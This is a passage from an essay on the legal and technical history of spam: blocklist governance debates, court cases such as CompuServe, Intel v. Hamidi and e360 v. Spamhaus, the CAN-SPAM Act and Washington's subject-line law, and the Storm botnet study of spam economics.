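Post's defence therefore required that receivers could choose among lists and that recipients could choose among receivers. Post accepted this. It would bother him if Microsoft built a blocklist into its own software, because of the company's position, and his analysis might change if customers across the country had only one or two providers. He did not think this described the internet of 1999, and he expected the shortage of providers in places such as Native American communities to be temporary.

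The class also discussed ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Zittrain suggested that networks "subscribed" to ICANN's list of names much as they subscribed to the RBL. Post thought ICANN needed formal accountability because the government wanted a single source of names, whereas many blocklist operators like Paul Vixie could compete with one another.

Vixie was less sure that this market would last. Spammers appeared on several lists at once, and each additional list made it harder for a network to get itself removed from all of them. He was trying to bring other lists under MAPS and expected the business to consolidate, but he suggested that one large operator could still offer receivers a choice of several lists. Post expected people to keep disagreeing about what spam was, which would sustain separate lists, and said that a single list would concern him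 more.

If one operator ran several lists, receivers could choose how strict to be, but a listed sender would have no one else to appeal to if that operator handled complaints badly. Filtering has since moved largely to a few big mailbox providers, which is much closer to the situation that worried Post than to the one he defended.

Vixie himself said that, viewed objectively, it sounded pretty bad that one man could block a massive part of the net without accountability. He would have preferred the law to stop spam, but expected nothing from Congress. He was also uneasy that some governments were using his system to block speech.

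At the end of the class, most of the law students voted that private boycott lists were not accountable enough. Zittrain agreed, but was glad to have his own mail filtered.

### Peer production of governance

In December 2003, some governments at a world summit in Geneva called for an international authority over the internet. Johnson, Crawford and Palfrey (2004), in *The Accountable Internet*, argued that no such authority was needed. They borrowed the term "peer production" from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who used it for work, such as free software, that people produce together without direction from an employer or a market. In the "peer production of governance", individuals, employers and internet providers produce social order through many separate decisions about whom to connect with.

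The theory starts from a difference between physical force and data. People accept a state with police and a monopoly on force because a stronger attacker can break down their door, but data cannot overpower a filter. A spammer can trick the filter by disguising a message's source, but if the filter can identify the source reliably, the recipient can always refuse the message. Johnson and colleagues concluded that any exchange of bits requires mutual consent.

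They expected better authentication to make a new default possible. Email had always accepted messages from everyone unless there was a reason to refuse. The new default would let people accept messages only from those they had some reason to trust, and a stranger would need an introduction. Suppose Anna accepts mail only from people she knows. A researcher who wants to reach her can ask one of her friends to forward a message. If she finds it useful, she adds the researcher to her list, and if the researcher later abuses her trust, she removes the name.

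This might suit Anna's private mailbox, but it would work badly for a removal firm, because most of its new customers are strangers. The firm would have to judge first messages another way, such as by the reputation of the service that sent them.

Johnson and colleagues also claimed an advantage they called congruence. People who make their own connection rules are the main ones who live with the results, so nobody has much reason to call the rules illegitimate. An elected global legislature, by contrast, would have to impose one set of values on a very diverse population that could not move elsewhere.

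Most people, however, never change their default settings. Johnson and colleagues expected companies to set these defaults and argued that competition would keep the companies honest. Customers notice when too much spam gets through, and they can switch providers. But while Anna can install another filter if her provider lets spam through, no software on her computer can recover a wanted message that the provider has refused. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged this danger of overblocking and hoped that competition and the world's diversity would reduce it.

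On free speech, they distinguished authenticating a sender from identifying one. A dissident could build a reputation under a pseudonym, and recipients who wanted to accept anonymous mail still could. They argued that the right to hand out a political leaflet does not oblige anyone to take it. They conceded that unpopular ideas might spread more slowly, but thought a message would get more attention if a friend recommended it.

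They admitted that providers would sometimes block innocent people who shared a network with wrongdoers, and that governments were, at least on paper, better at establishing guilt before punishing anyone. They answered that no single provider could banish a sender from the whole internet, because the sender could go through an intermediary or rebuild trust one connection at a time. That answer is weaker when many receivers copy the same list, because one listing can then block the sender from many networks at once.

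The last objection concerned common carriage, the duty of businesses such as telephone companies to serve everyone. If calls moved onto the internet, a right to refuse connections might cut people off from a service they depended on. Johnson and colleagues replied that internet providers had never had to accept all traffic, and that a right to connect would amount to a right to be trusted without good reason. They argued that the sender should have to persuade the recipient, and accepted that this might mean giving up the ideal of universal connection.

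The main difficulty is that someone other than the recipient often refuses the message. If Anna's employer blocks a shop's newsletter that she asked for, she doesn't receive it, even though she and the shop both consented. The employer's rule affects people who did not make it, so congruence is lost.

Johnson and colleagues tried to address this by setting conditions. No internet provider should have a monopoly, and where one was unavoidable, customers might need to be able to buy filtering separately from the connection. Providers should disclose what they filter. Users would also need tools to see which parts of the internet they could reach, and a way to keep their online identity when they changed providers. Anna would find it much easier to leave a provider that blocks too much if she could take her address with her.

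Disclosure was the most awkward condition. In the same article, Johnson and colleagues warn that a provider may be unwise to reveal exactly what its filters check, because spammers will work around those checks. They also suggest that some providers might compete on results alone. But customers seldom know what mail they have lost, so such competition may reward a filter that blocks too much.

### Two tests of legitimacy

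Froomkin judged blocklists by a standard from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under this standard, a rule is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure in which everyone affected can meaningfully take part. Participants must try to persuade one another with reasons rather than simply use whatever power they have.

Usenet cancellations had some claim to meet this standard because volunteers usually discussed them in a public newsgroup. Froomkin thought the RBL had a much weaker claim. MAPS and its subscribers each decided separately, and the people affected never deliberated together. The boycott worked by intimidating providers, and Froomkin concluded, "Retaliation might be effective, but it is not discourse." The boycott also cut off innocent users, which he thought came dangerously close to censorship.

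Froomkin thought the history did not support the reply that an existing consensus against spam justified the force, because Cancelmoose and MAPS had both acted first and gained their support later. The growing number of subscribers showed substantial agreement with MAPS, but probably not consensus, and people could hate spam without approving of self-appointed enforcers.

Habermas's standard is very demanding. Froomkin's main example of a body that met it was the IETF, and he did not think Habermas believed the American political system met it. Blocklists could therefore fail the standard without being less legitimate than an ordinary statute. Their failure does show that voluntary adoption by network operators cannot replace the participation of senders and recipients.

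*Cyberspace Self-Governance* (Netanel, 2000) examined, for online rules in general, the claim that users consent to a set of rules because they can always leave for another. Netanel admitted never having chosen a website for its conditions of use. Reading and comparing every site's rules would take so long that it would destroy much of the internet's value, and people who stay may not know the rules.

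The problem was worse with blocklists. To choose a provider by its filtering, Anna would have had to find out which lists it used, who was on them and how often they were wrong. Even a diligent customer would have struggled to do this because the full RBL was confidential.

Economists often argue that a few well-informed customers are enough to discipline a market. Netanel objected that nobody elected those customers to represent the rest, and that a company can satisfy them separately while treating everyone else as before. Some users of ORBS similarly made an exception for MIT while treating other senders as before.

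Leaving is also hard because people have learned to use their current service and tend to overvalue what they already have. Netanel called the freedom to go elsewhere "highly chimerical" for an excluded email host, because exclusion cuts the host off from so many of the people it wants to reach. He wanted democratic states to regulate selectively, weighing the benefit in each case against the harm to free speech and association.

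### Receivers sue senders

While the professors argued about legitimacy, American courts were deciding what receivers could legally do. The first important case began in 1996, when the online service CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions, a bulk mailer that also became an early target of the RBL. In October the court temporarily ordered Cyber Promotions to stop, and in February 1997 it considered whether to extend the order.

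The facts the judge set out in *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (Graham, 1997) favoured CompuServe. It had told Cyber Promotions to stop and installed filters. Cyber Promotions responded by sending more mail, falsifying its origin and disguising its servers. CompuServe's subscribers paid for their time online. They sent it about 9,970 complaints of junk email in November 1996, compared with around 200 the previous year, and some closed their accounts.

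CompuServe relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. The owner must show some harm, such as damage to the property's condition or value, loss of its use for a substantial time, or injury to a related legally protected interest. Touching the property is not enough. Cyber Promotions cited a case in which a dog's owner lost a claim against someone who had pulled the dog's ears without hurting it.

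Graham found that the bulk mail had harmed CompuServe. It took up disk space and processing power that would otherwise have served subscribers. Because the return addresses were false, CompuServe's computers also had to try to return undeliverable messages to addresses that did not exist. The equipment was worth less to CompuServe even though nobody had physically damaged it, and subscribers' annoyance had hurt its business reputation.

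Cyber Promotions argued that it had a right to send the messages. Graham accepted that CompuServe, by offering internet email, had tacitly invited anyone to write to its subscribers. But an owner's consent has limits, and CompuServe had repeatedly told Cyber Promotions to stop. Graham granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues.

The reasoning also supported filtering. Owners of movable property have little legal recourse against harmless interference because they may use reasonable force to protect their property. Graham treated technical defences as the equivalent of that force for a mail server, and said a receiver should try all reasonable defences before suing.

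Graham based the ruling on a substantial volume of mail, repeated demands to stop and deliberate evasion of the filters, so it did not make every unwanted email a trespass. Other providers used the ruling successfully within those limits. Fibbe calls it the most influential of the providers' cases against spammers in *Screen-scraping and Harmful Cybertrespass After Intel*. In 1998, a federal court in Virginia relied on it in ruling for America Online against a company that had sent America Online's subscribers more than 60 million messages, according to Internet Library.

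*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) showed the limit of the claim. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails over nearly two years criticising the company's employment practices. Each went to thousands of employees, up to 35,000. Hamidi took people off his list if they asked, but evaded Intel's attempts to block his messages. Lower courts ordered him to stop sending them.

The California Supreme Court reversed that decision four to three because Hamidi's emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Intel had lost some of its employees' time and disliked what they were reading, but neither was an injury to the computers. The majority said its decision left internet providers' remedies against bulk commercial spam intact.

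Intel could still filter Hamidi's messages, but it could no longer have a court punish him for sending them. A receiver may likewise be free to refuse small numbers of unwanted messages, including polite enquiries from an AI agent, but have no claim in trespass against the sender.

### Senders sue those who block them

Vixie told the Harvard class he had assumed that somebody would soon sue MAPS, and that the courts would then settle what Congress would not. Lawsuits came about a year later. Media3, a web-hosting company, sued after MAPS listed it over customers whose websites offered services to spammers. In January 2001, a federal court in Massachusetts refused a preliminary injunction against MAPS. Froomkin reads the decision as suggesting that MAPS was safe from suit as long as the networks it listed were in fact enabling spam.

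The ruling was encouraging for MAPS, but it decided only whether the court should intervene before trial and did not approve blocklists in general. Froomkin read it as also leaving room for a challenge from a network that could show MAPS had its facts wrong.

Receivers had a stronger defence in Section 230(c)(2) of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. This fits a mailbox provider that filters spam. A separate clause covers those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, and it could fit the operator of a blocklist.

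A court applied the first clause in *e360Insight v. Comcast* (2008). The marketing company e360 sued Comcast, a large internet provider, for blocking its email. e360 argued that it was not a spammer because it complied with CAN-SPAM, the federal spam law of 2003. Judge James Zagel ruled for Comcast without a trial. Under the clause, a provider that blocks a message in good faith is not liable even if it is mistaken. If Comcast had to prove in court that each message was spam, the clause would give it very little protection.

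The immunity still depends on good faith, so a sender could try to show that a provider had blocked it for some other motive. But e360 had no claim if the provider had made an honest error. Most wrongly blocked senders can therefore only use the provider's appeals process, if it has one, or rely on pressure from the provider's customers. The law thus relies, much as Post did, on customers being able to choose among providers, but it doesn't require that they have that choice.

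The same company had already sued Spamhaus, a British non-profit that had listed it as a spammer. In 2006 e360 and its owner, David Linhardt, filed suit in Illinois for defamation and for interfering with existing and prospective business. As Hamilton (2011) recounts in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Spamhaus first objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending the case. The court therefore gave e360 a default judgment, which treats the defendant as liable without deciding whether the accusations are true.

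The award shrank each time a court examined it.

| Year | Damages awarded | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $11,715,000 | Linhardt's own sworn estimate, which nobody challenged |
| 2007 | None for the time being | An appeals court upheld liability but set the sum aside |
| 2010 | $27,002 | One month's income from three customers, plus two nominal dollars |
| 2011 | $3 | Nominal damages only |

The first figure included $9,250,000 for work that e360 said it might have won from prospective customers, according to *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, on Justia. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois also issued an injunction in September 2006, which Spamhaus did not obey. A month later e360 asked the judge to hold Spamhaus in contempt. The judge refused but left e360 free to ask again, according to *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006).

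Spamhaus then returned to defend itself. In 2007 the appeals court held that Spamhaus had given up its objection to jurisdiction by withdrawing its answer. But the court threw out the injunction and the damages, because Linhardt's statement alone could not establish the loss with reasonable certainty, according to FindLaw's summary of *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007).

Back in the lower court, Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning. e360 missed a deadline for answering questions, then named sixteen new witnesses and raised its claim to about $135 million. The judge excluded the witnesses and the increase. According to CircleID, e360 had lowered its estimate to $122 million by trial and to $30 million by closing argument. Pinsent Masons reports in *11m spamhaus damages award reduced to 27000* that Linhardt's accounts showed several of his companies had together made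 only $332,000 in profit over five years.

The judge found that the listing had ended e360's contracts with three customers. He awarded e360 only one month's income from those customers because such contracts seldom lasted long. Hamilton and the other appeal judges threw out that award because e360 had calculated lost revenue instead of lost profit.

Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory, and financially it was. But the courts never decided whether Spamhaus had been right to list e360 or what a blocklist owes to those it lists, because Spamhaus's default had settled liability against it at the outset. CircleID thought that Spamhaus had a viable defence under Section 230, but that it was lost amid the procedural complications.

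During the case e360 had also asked who at Spamhaus had decided to list it. The judge refused to order an answer because e360 had asked too late. Hamilton agreed, and also doubted that anyone at Spamhaus could have helped calculate the damage. Spamhaus published its list for free and did not record who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how many of e360's messages had failed to arrive.

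## CAN-SPAM and other spam laws since 2003

While courts were deciding what mail receivers could refuse, state legislatures were regulating senders. By late 2003, 36 states had passed spam laws, according to Rebecca Coyne's history in Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty-two required senders to put a label such as "ADV" at the start of an advertisement's subject line, so that recipients could filter advertisements with a single rule. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest by adopting opt-in, which requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them any advertising.

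Advertisers objected that they could not comply with so many different state laws, and an email address does not show which state its owner lives in. Congress agreed, and in December 2003 it almost unanimously passed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM. The Act took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's opt-in law had been due to start, and overrode most of the state laws.

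The CAN-SPAM Act allows marketers to send unsolicited commercial email as long as they meet certain conditions, such as giving recipients a way to opt out (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

### What a sender must do

The *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003) applies to email whose primary purpose is to advertise a commercial product or service. It covers the shop's newsletter to Anna, even if the shop sends only one copy. A receipt for something she has bought only needs honest headers. Unlike Spamhaus's definition of spam, the Act leaves out charity appeals and campaign messages. It probably also leaves out the twenty emails sent by the agent of the woman who wants quotes from removal firms, because she is looking to buy something rather than advertise it.

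According to *Political Spam* (Slawson, 2024), Congress left political email out of the CAN-SPAM Act because it feared a free speech challenge. Slawson reports that one political group gave its name as "Your Order Confirmation" and put an order number in the subject line. A shop that advertised this way would risk breaking the Act.

The shop must meet five main conditions:

- The headers, which show who sent the message and where it came from, must not be materially false or misleading.
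- The subject line must not be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about an important fact in the message, if the shop knows this or should know it.
- The newsletter must make clear that it is an advertisement, unless Anna has already consented to receive it, and must give a valid postal address. Congress did not let regulators use this condition to prescribe a particular label such as "ADV".
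- The newsletter must offer a way to opt out that works for at least 30 days after the shop sends it.
- Once Anna opts out, the shop has ten business days to stop, and it may not sell or pass on her address.

The shop cannot avoid these duties by hiring someone else to send the newsletter, because the Act treats a person who pays for a message as having initiated it. The Act also lists aggravated violations, such as sending an unlawful message to addresses that a program has guessed or has collected from a website that promised not to share them.

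Opt-out rules leave most of the work to recipients. Under them, 1,000 businesses can each lawfully email Anna once, and she has to opt out 1,000 times to be sure that none of them emails her again. Under opt-in rules, none of them could email her until she agreed.

### Who may sue

The Act gives a private right of action, meaning a right for a person or organisation to sue over a violation, to "a provider of Internet access service adversely affected by" certain violations. Coyne writes that the Act contains no such right, which is true for Anna and for an employer whose staff receive spam, but not for these providers.

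| Who may sue | On what grounds | Damages set by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and other federal agencies for some industries | Any violation | None; agencies use their existing powers, including civil penalties |
| State attorneys general | False headers, misleading subject lines or unlabelled sexual material; a pattern of breaking the other conditions | Up to $250 per message, with a limit of $2 million |
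| Providers of internet access | False headers, aggravated violations or unlabelled sexual material; a pattern of misleading subject lines or of breaking the other conditions | Up to $100 per message for false headers and $25 for other violations, with a limit of $1 million |
| Recipients, and businesses that merely receive spam | None | None |

The limits on damages do not apply to false headers. States and providers can claim their actual losses instead if those are larger, and a court can triple the damages set by the Act if the sender acted wilfully or committed an aggravated violation. With tripling, a provider can win up to $300 for a single email. A provider that sues also risks having to pay the sender's legal fees, since the court may order either side to pay the other's.

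Those sums attracted James Gordon, whose case decided how far the right extends. Gordon owned the domain gordonworks.com and ran it on server space leased from GoDaddy. He created email accounts for himself and about six friends and relatives, then used the addresses to enter online promotions and prize draws. By his own estimate, he joined 100 to 150 mailing lists. He collected the resulting mail instead of blocking it, and sued the marketing company Virtumundo for several million dollars over about 13,800 emails. His only income came from settlements of such lawsuits.

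In *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected Gordon's claim for two reasons. First, he was not a provider of internet access. He had created accounts for other people, but GoDaddy owned and maintained the server and Verizon supplied his connection. Second, the emails had not adversely affected him in the sense the Act required. A provider must show real harm of a kind that providers suffer, such as crashes or the cost of extra bandwidth, equipment and staff. The annoyance of reading spam and the ordinary costs of running a mail service do not qualify. The provider must also connect the harm to the kind of email that the Act regulates.

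The judges said that courts could presume such harm when a well-known provider sued, but should look closely at anyone whose status was in doubt. They declined to define exactly who counted as a provider. Eric Goldman's *An End to Spam Litigation Factories?* (2009) calls the opinion "broad but muddy" and notes that a lower court had ordered Gordon to pay more than $100,000 in legal fees. A volunteer who runs a small mail server might well hesitate to sue after that. Large providers kept a clear right to sue, but were also the best able to protect themselves with filters.

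### Lawful mail that receivers refuse

One clause of the Act leaves other laws to determine whether a provider may lawfully decline to carry or store certain types of email. Receivers already had the right to refuse mail under property law, but the clause prevents a sender from arguing that a receiver must accept a message because it complies with CAN-SPAM.

White Buffalo Ventures, which ran a dating service aimed at University of Texas students, tested this soon after the Act took effect. It obtained the students' email addresses through a public records request and sent them advertisements that met the Act's conditions. The university blocked the emails. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that CAN-SPAM did not override the university's policy and the policy did not violate the company's freedom of speech.

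The statute therefore set a minimum, and receivers decided what a business had to do to reach an inbox. Congress stated in the Act that federal legislation alone could not solve the spam problem and that technical measures would be necessary. Receivers later imposed duties that the Act does not contain, such as the one-click unsubscribe that large mailbox providers now require of bulk senders. But Congress gave senders no way to appeal these stricter rules and recipients no part in writing them.

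### Compliance and enforcement

According to Coyne, the filtering company MX Logic found that 97% of spam in 2004 violated the Act. America Online saw a 10% rise in spam from abroad. Slawson cites estimates that spam made up just over half of the world's email in 2003 and between 60% and 90% in 2007. But spam was already growing fast before the Act. Congress cited an estimate that it had risen from 7% of email in 2001 to more than half in 2003, so the later increase does not show that the Act had no effect.

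MX Logic's figure covers only mail that it classed as spam, so it is weak evidence about newsletters from ordinary shops. By contrast, FTC staff tested leading online retailers in 2005 and found that 89% honoured requests to stop sending email. Some would probably have done so even without the law, to keep their customers. Regulators could also find these retailers, unlike most spammers.

CAN-SPAM gave the FTC the main responsibility for enforcement but, as Coyne points out, no additional money or staff. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 for each unlawful email, which would ruin any bulk mailer. Actual penalties have been far smaller. In August 2024 the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over marketing emails that, according to the FTC, lacked a postal address or a way to opt out, or kept coming after people had asked the company to stop. The FTC called it the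 largest penalty it had obtained under the Act.

Congress also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, similar to the do-not-call list for telephone marketing. Anna could have registered her address once instead of opting out of each business's mail. In June 2004 the FTC advised against it. Honest marketers would remove registered addresses from their lists, but spammers might use the registry to find out which addresses were in use. Even if the FTC never published the registry, a spammer could submit a million guessed addresses for checking and see which were registered. The FTC also worried that a registry would expose children's addresses.

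The FTC also objected that it could not enforce a registry against spammers it was unable to find. Telephone companies could usually trace a call, but email at the time let senders forge their identity. The FTC concluded that a registry would not reduce spam, and might increase it, until the industry had a reliable way to authenticate where messages came from.

### Opt-in in the European Union and Canada

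The European Union adopted an opt-in rule in 2002, a year before Congress settled on opt-out. Its directive on privacy and electronic communications requires businesses to get an individual's consent before sending marketing email, with an exception for existing customers. If Anna gives a shop her address when she buys a lamp, the shop can email her about similar products, provided that it lets her refuse both at the time of the purchase and in every later message. The directive leaves each member state to decide how far to protect companies that receive marketing email.

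Canada's anti-spam law, in force since July 2014, is stricter in some respects. It requires consent for commercial messages to companies as well as individuals, and even an email asking for consent counts as a commercial message. Consent is implied in some cases, such as for two years after a purchase. The law also exempts messages that only ask a business about what it does or sells, so the request for quotes from removal firms would be lawful. Companies can face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars. Recipients were due to gain a right to sue in 2017, but the government suspended that part of the law after businesses objected.

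Both approaches seem to have reduced spam from domestic senders. The European Commission reported in 2006 that the Dutch regulator had cut spam from the Netherlands by 85% with only five full-time staff. In 2015 the email security company Cloudmark found that spam sent from Canada had fallen by 37% since the new law took effect, and that Canadians were receiving 29% less email of all kinds.

These figures only compare one period with another, so other changes may explain part of the decline. Spammers may also have moved their servers abroad. The 29% decline includes mail from legitimate businesses that stopped writing because they could not prove consent, and Canadians may have wanted some of that mail. Still, the figures suggest that opt-in rules can change how much mail identifiable businesses send. The Dutch result suggests that a small, active regulator can achieve a lot against spammers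 within its reach.

### Washington's law on subject lines

CAN-SPAM overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception" in a message. It therefore ended state opt-in and labeling requirements, but it leaves general laws, such as those on trespass and contract, in place.

Gordon's case tested that exception too. He had also sued under Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act of 1998, which bars senders from obscuring where a message came from and lets recipients sue. He complained that sender addresses such as "CriminalJustice@vm-mail.com" did not name Virtumundo. The Ninth Circuit said that anyone could look up the domain and see that Virtumundo owned it. It held that states could prohibit fraud and similar wrongs, but could not punish immaterial mistakes or require the sender's name in a particular place.

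The Washington law also bars false or misleading information in subject lines, a rule that attracted little attention until 2025. Two customers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy over emails that said a 50% discount was ending, or that an offer was for "today only", when the offer continued afterwards. Old Navy argued that the law prohibited only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court held that the law covered any false or misleading information in the subject line. A recipient could claim $500 per email without proving a loss, because receiving the email was the injury.

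Recipients' lawyers responded quickly with lawsuits. *Washington's CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (Cooley, 2026) counts more than 100 in the following twelve months, compared with eight in the previous two decades. *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) puts the number at nearly 200.

Legislators then narrowed the law. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a state senate report stated that the legislature had not intended the court's reading. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) cut the damages to $100 per email, or the recipient's actual loss if greater. It also made senders liable only if they knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the subject line was false or misleading. The changes apply to lawsuits begun on or after 11 June 2026, even over older emails. Cooley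 calculates that a misleading email to a million Washington residents could still cost a company up to $100 million.

Retailers have also argued, without much success, that CAN-SPAM overrides the subject line rule. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the argument in January in a case against Nike. Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN‑SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026) describes several similar rulings. Congress let states punish deception, and a false deadline for a discount is much closer to that than Virtumundo's unfamiliar domain names were.

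Defendants have had more success arguing that the plaintiff has not suffered the concrete injury required for a federal court to hear a case. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington held that a recipient of such emails had not shown a concrete injury. The recipient appealed, and other judges have paused similar cases until the appeal is decided, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back*. The firm adds that plaintiffs' lawyers are increasingly suing in other states, including California and Florida.

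A defeat on appeal would not necessarily end the Washington suits, because the federal requirement does not bind state courts. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reports that a federal judge sent cases against Macy's and Audible back to state court in September 2026. The following month, a state judge let a case against Nike proceed, according to Law360's *Nike Loses Bid To End Suit Over Misleading Email Promos*.

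The state laws that survived CAN-SPAM give recipients real power, but only against deceptive email. If Anna lived in Washington, she could sue a shop for a false "last chance" claim in a newsletter she had asked for, but she could not use that law against a stranger who sent her a truthful advertisement every day.

### Did CAN-SPAM end something better?

Coyne argues that the Act eliminated stronger alternatives and treats this as a warning about federal attempts to override state AI laws. Coyne is largely right about the law itself. Congress ended opt-in and compulsory labels, along with most suits by recipients over unwanted but truthful mail. It was not obvious that Congress had to do this. It had banned unsolicited fax advertising in 1991, and courts upheld the ban because the advertisements shifted costs to recipients and interfered with their private communications. Email advertising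 also shifts costs to recipients, though each message costs them much less than a fax.

It is harder to show that the alternatives would have worked. If 97% of spam already violated a fairly lenient law, its senders had little reason to obey a stricter one. Much spam also came from abroad or from senders nobody could trace. Coyne acknowledges these difficulties and does not claim the states would have found a complete solution.

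A stricter law can still make enforcement easier. Under opt-in, a regulator does not need to prove that an advertisement was deceptive, because sending it without consent is itself a violation. Letting recipients sue also supplements an agency that has few staff with many potential enforcers. But someone still has to find the sender, and private plaintiffs have an incentive to sue companies that are easy to find and able to pay. Gordon sued a registered marketing company, and the recent Washington cases target well-known retailers.

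Congress had little basis for dismissing the state laws. It found that they did not appear to have worked, partly because honest businesses could not tell which ones applied to them. That confusion was a good reason to want a single standard, but it hardly explains why dishonest businesses kept sending spam. Slawson notes that most of the state laws had not been in force long enough to judge.

The Canadian figures suggest that Americans lost some protection from ordinary businesses that would have obeyed an opt-in law. There is much less reason to think they lost an effective remedy against fraudulent spam. The evidence on both points would be better if California had required opt-in for a few years while other states used opt-out rules, but CAN-SPAM prevented that comparison.

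## Botnets and the economics of spam, 2003 to 2012

CAN-SPAM took effect just as the people behind spam were becoming much harder to find. Blocklists had pushed many administrators to close their open relays, so spammers needed other machines whose mail receivers still accepted. They first turned to badly configured proxies, programs that pass on internet traffic for other people. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) reports that one blocklist had about 2.6 million entries for such proxies on a typical day in June 2004. Spammers also began to use viruses that gave them control of ordinary home and office computers. A network of these hijacked computers is called a botnet, and each computer in it is a bot.

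A single virus could turn a huge number of machines into bots. When MyDoom spread in January 2004, it infected the machines of one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider. Laurie and Clayton calculated that, at the same rate, it would have infected three million machines across the internet.

Refusing mail from known bad IP addresses had worked on companies like Microsoft because their customers noticed the bounced mail and complained. The owner of a hijacked computer usually didn't know it was sending spam. Her own email normally went out through her provider's server, so it still arrived if a blocklist included her home IP address. She therefore had no reason to clean the machine, and the spammer lost only one of many thousands of addresses.

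### Inside the Storm botnet

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied a botnet called Storm from the inside. A few master servers sent commands, which some infected computers relayed to the rest. When a bot requested work, it received a message template, a list of email addresses and lists of words to insert. It generated a different message for each address, tried to deliver them all and reported which ones had gone through. The variation helped the spam get past filters that checked for repeated text.

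Blocklists reacted quickly. The researchers checked the bots against the Composite Blocking List, which contained four to six million IP addresses that had sent mail to spamtraps. Of the 40,864 bots that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and half of the rest were added within 90 minutes.

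Even so, receiving servers accepted about 24% of the messages in Storm's largest campaign. Some receivers apparently did not use such a list, and many small domains seemed to have no effective defence. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm could also add between 3,500 and 8,500 bots a day by sending fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing the virus.

Blocking a bot's address could also block other computers that used it. On an academic network in North Carolina, 19 infected computers shared a single address, along with any healthy ones on the same connection.

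### Twenty-eight sales

To find out what spam earned, the researchers infected eight of their own machines with Storm, which used them to relay commands. In the spam templates that passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. The bots would have sent the spam anyway, so the experiment did not increase the amount anyone received.

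The main campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days in March and April 2008, it produced these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by a receiving server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the website, excluding automated ones | 10,522 |
| Attempts to pay | 28 |

The copied pharmacy showed an error at checkout, so the researchers had to assume that all 28 people would have completed their purchases. The orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products. The experiment covered roughly 1.5% of Storm. At the same rate, a campaign sent continuously by the whole botnet would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

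That projection is uncertain because it rests on 28 events in one campaign. Chance alone could easily have moved the number by a third, and Kanich and colleagues strongly cautioned other researchers against applying their conversion rate elsewhere. Still, the projection suggests that some popular estimates were far too high, such as one security expert's claim that Storm's spam earned millions of dollars every day.

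### The spammer's break-even sum

Filters add one term, p, to the break-even condition for a bulk mailing:

p × r × m > c.

Here p is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the number of sales per message in an inbox, m is the spammer's income per sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. A better filter lowers p.

In the pharmacy campaign, p × r was 28 sales divided by 347.6 million messages, or one sale per 12.4 million. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers 40% to 50% of each sale, so m was at most about $49. Botnet owners reportedly charged a little under $80 to send a million messages. At these prices a spammer needed one sale per 610,000 messages to break even, about twenty times Storm's rate. A spammer who hired a botnet for this campaign would have paid almost $28,000 and earned less than $1,400.

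Yet the spam continued. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves, since it targeted much the same mix of email domains as the messages that spread the virus. If so, the owners did not have to pay the market price, and they could make money as long as sending a million messages cost them less than the $3.93 or so it brought in.

Suppose it cost them $1 per million, an invented figure. The table shows what happens as filters improve and nothing else changes.

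| Messages reaching inboxes | Income per million sent | Profit per million sent | Messages needed for $1,000 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2008 | $3.93 | $2.93 | 341 million |
| Half as many | $1.96 | $0.96 | 1,036 million |
| A quarter as many | $0.98 | –$0.02 | No number is enough |

If a filter halves the spam that gets through, the campaign stays profitable, but its owners must send three times as much to earn the same amount. Receivers then have more spam to process, and people without the improved filter may get more of it in their inboxes. The stronger filter makes the campaign unprofitable, at least until its owners find cheaper bots, a more lucrative product or wording that the filter misses.

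Filters also vary among receivers. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let through about 7 in every 100,000 of the pharmacy messages, and Hotmail let through none. Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo together hosted only about a sixth of the addresses Storm targeted. Further improvements at those three companies would have barely reduced the spammers' income, which presumably came mostly from people with weaker filters.

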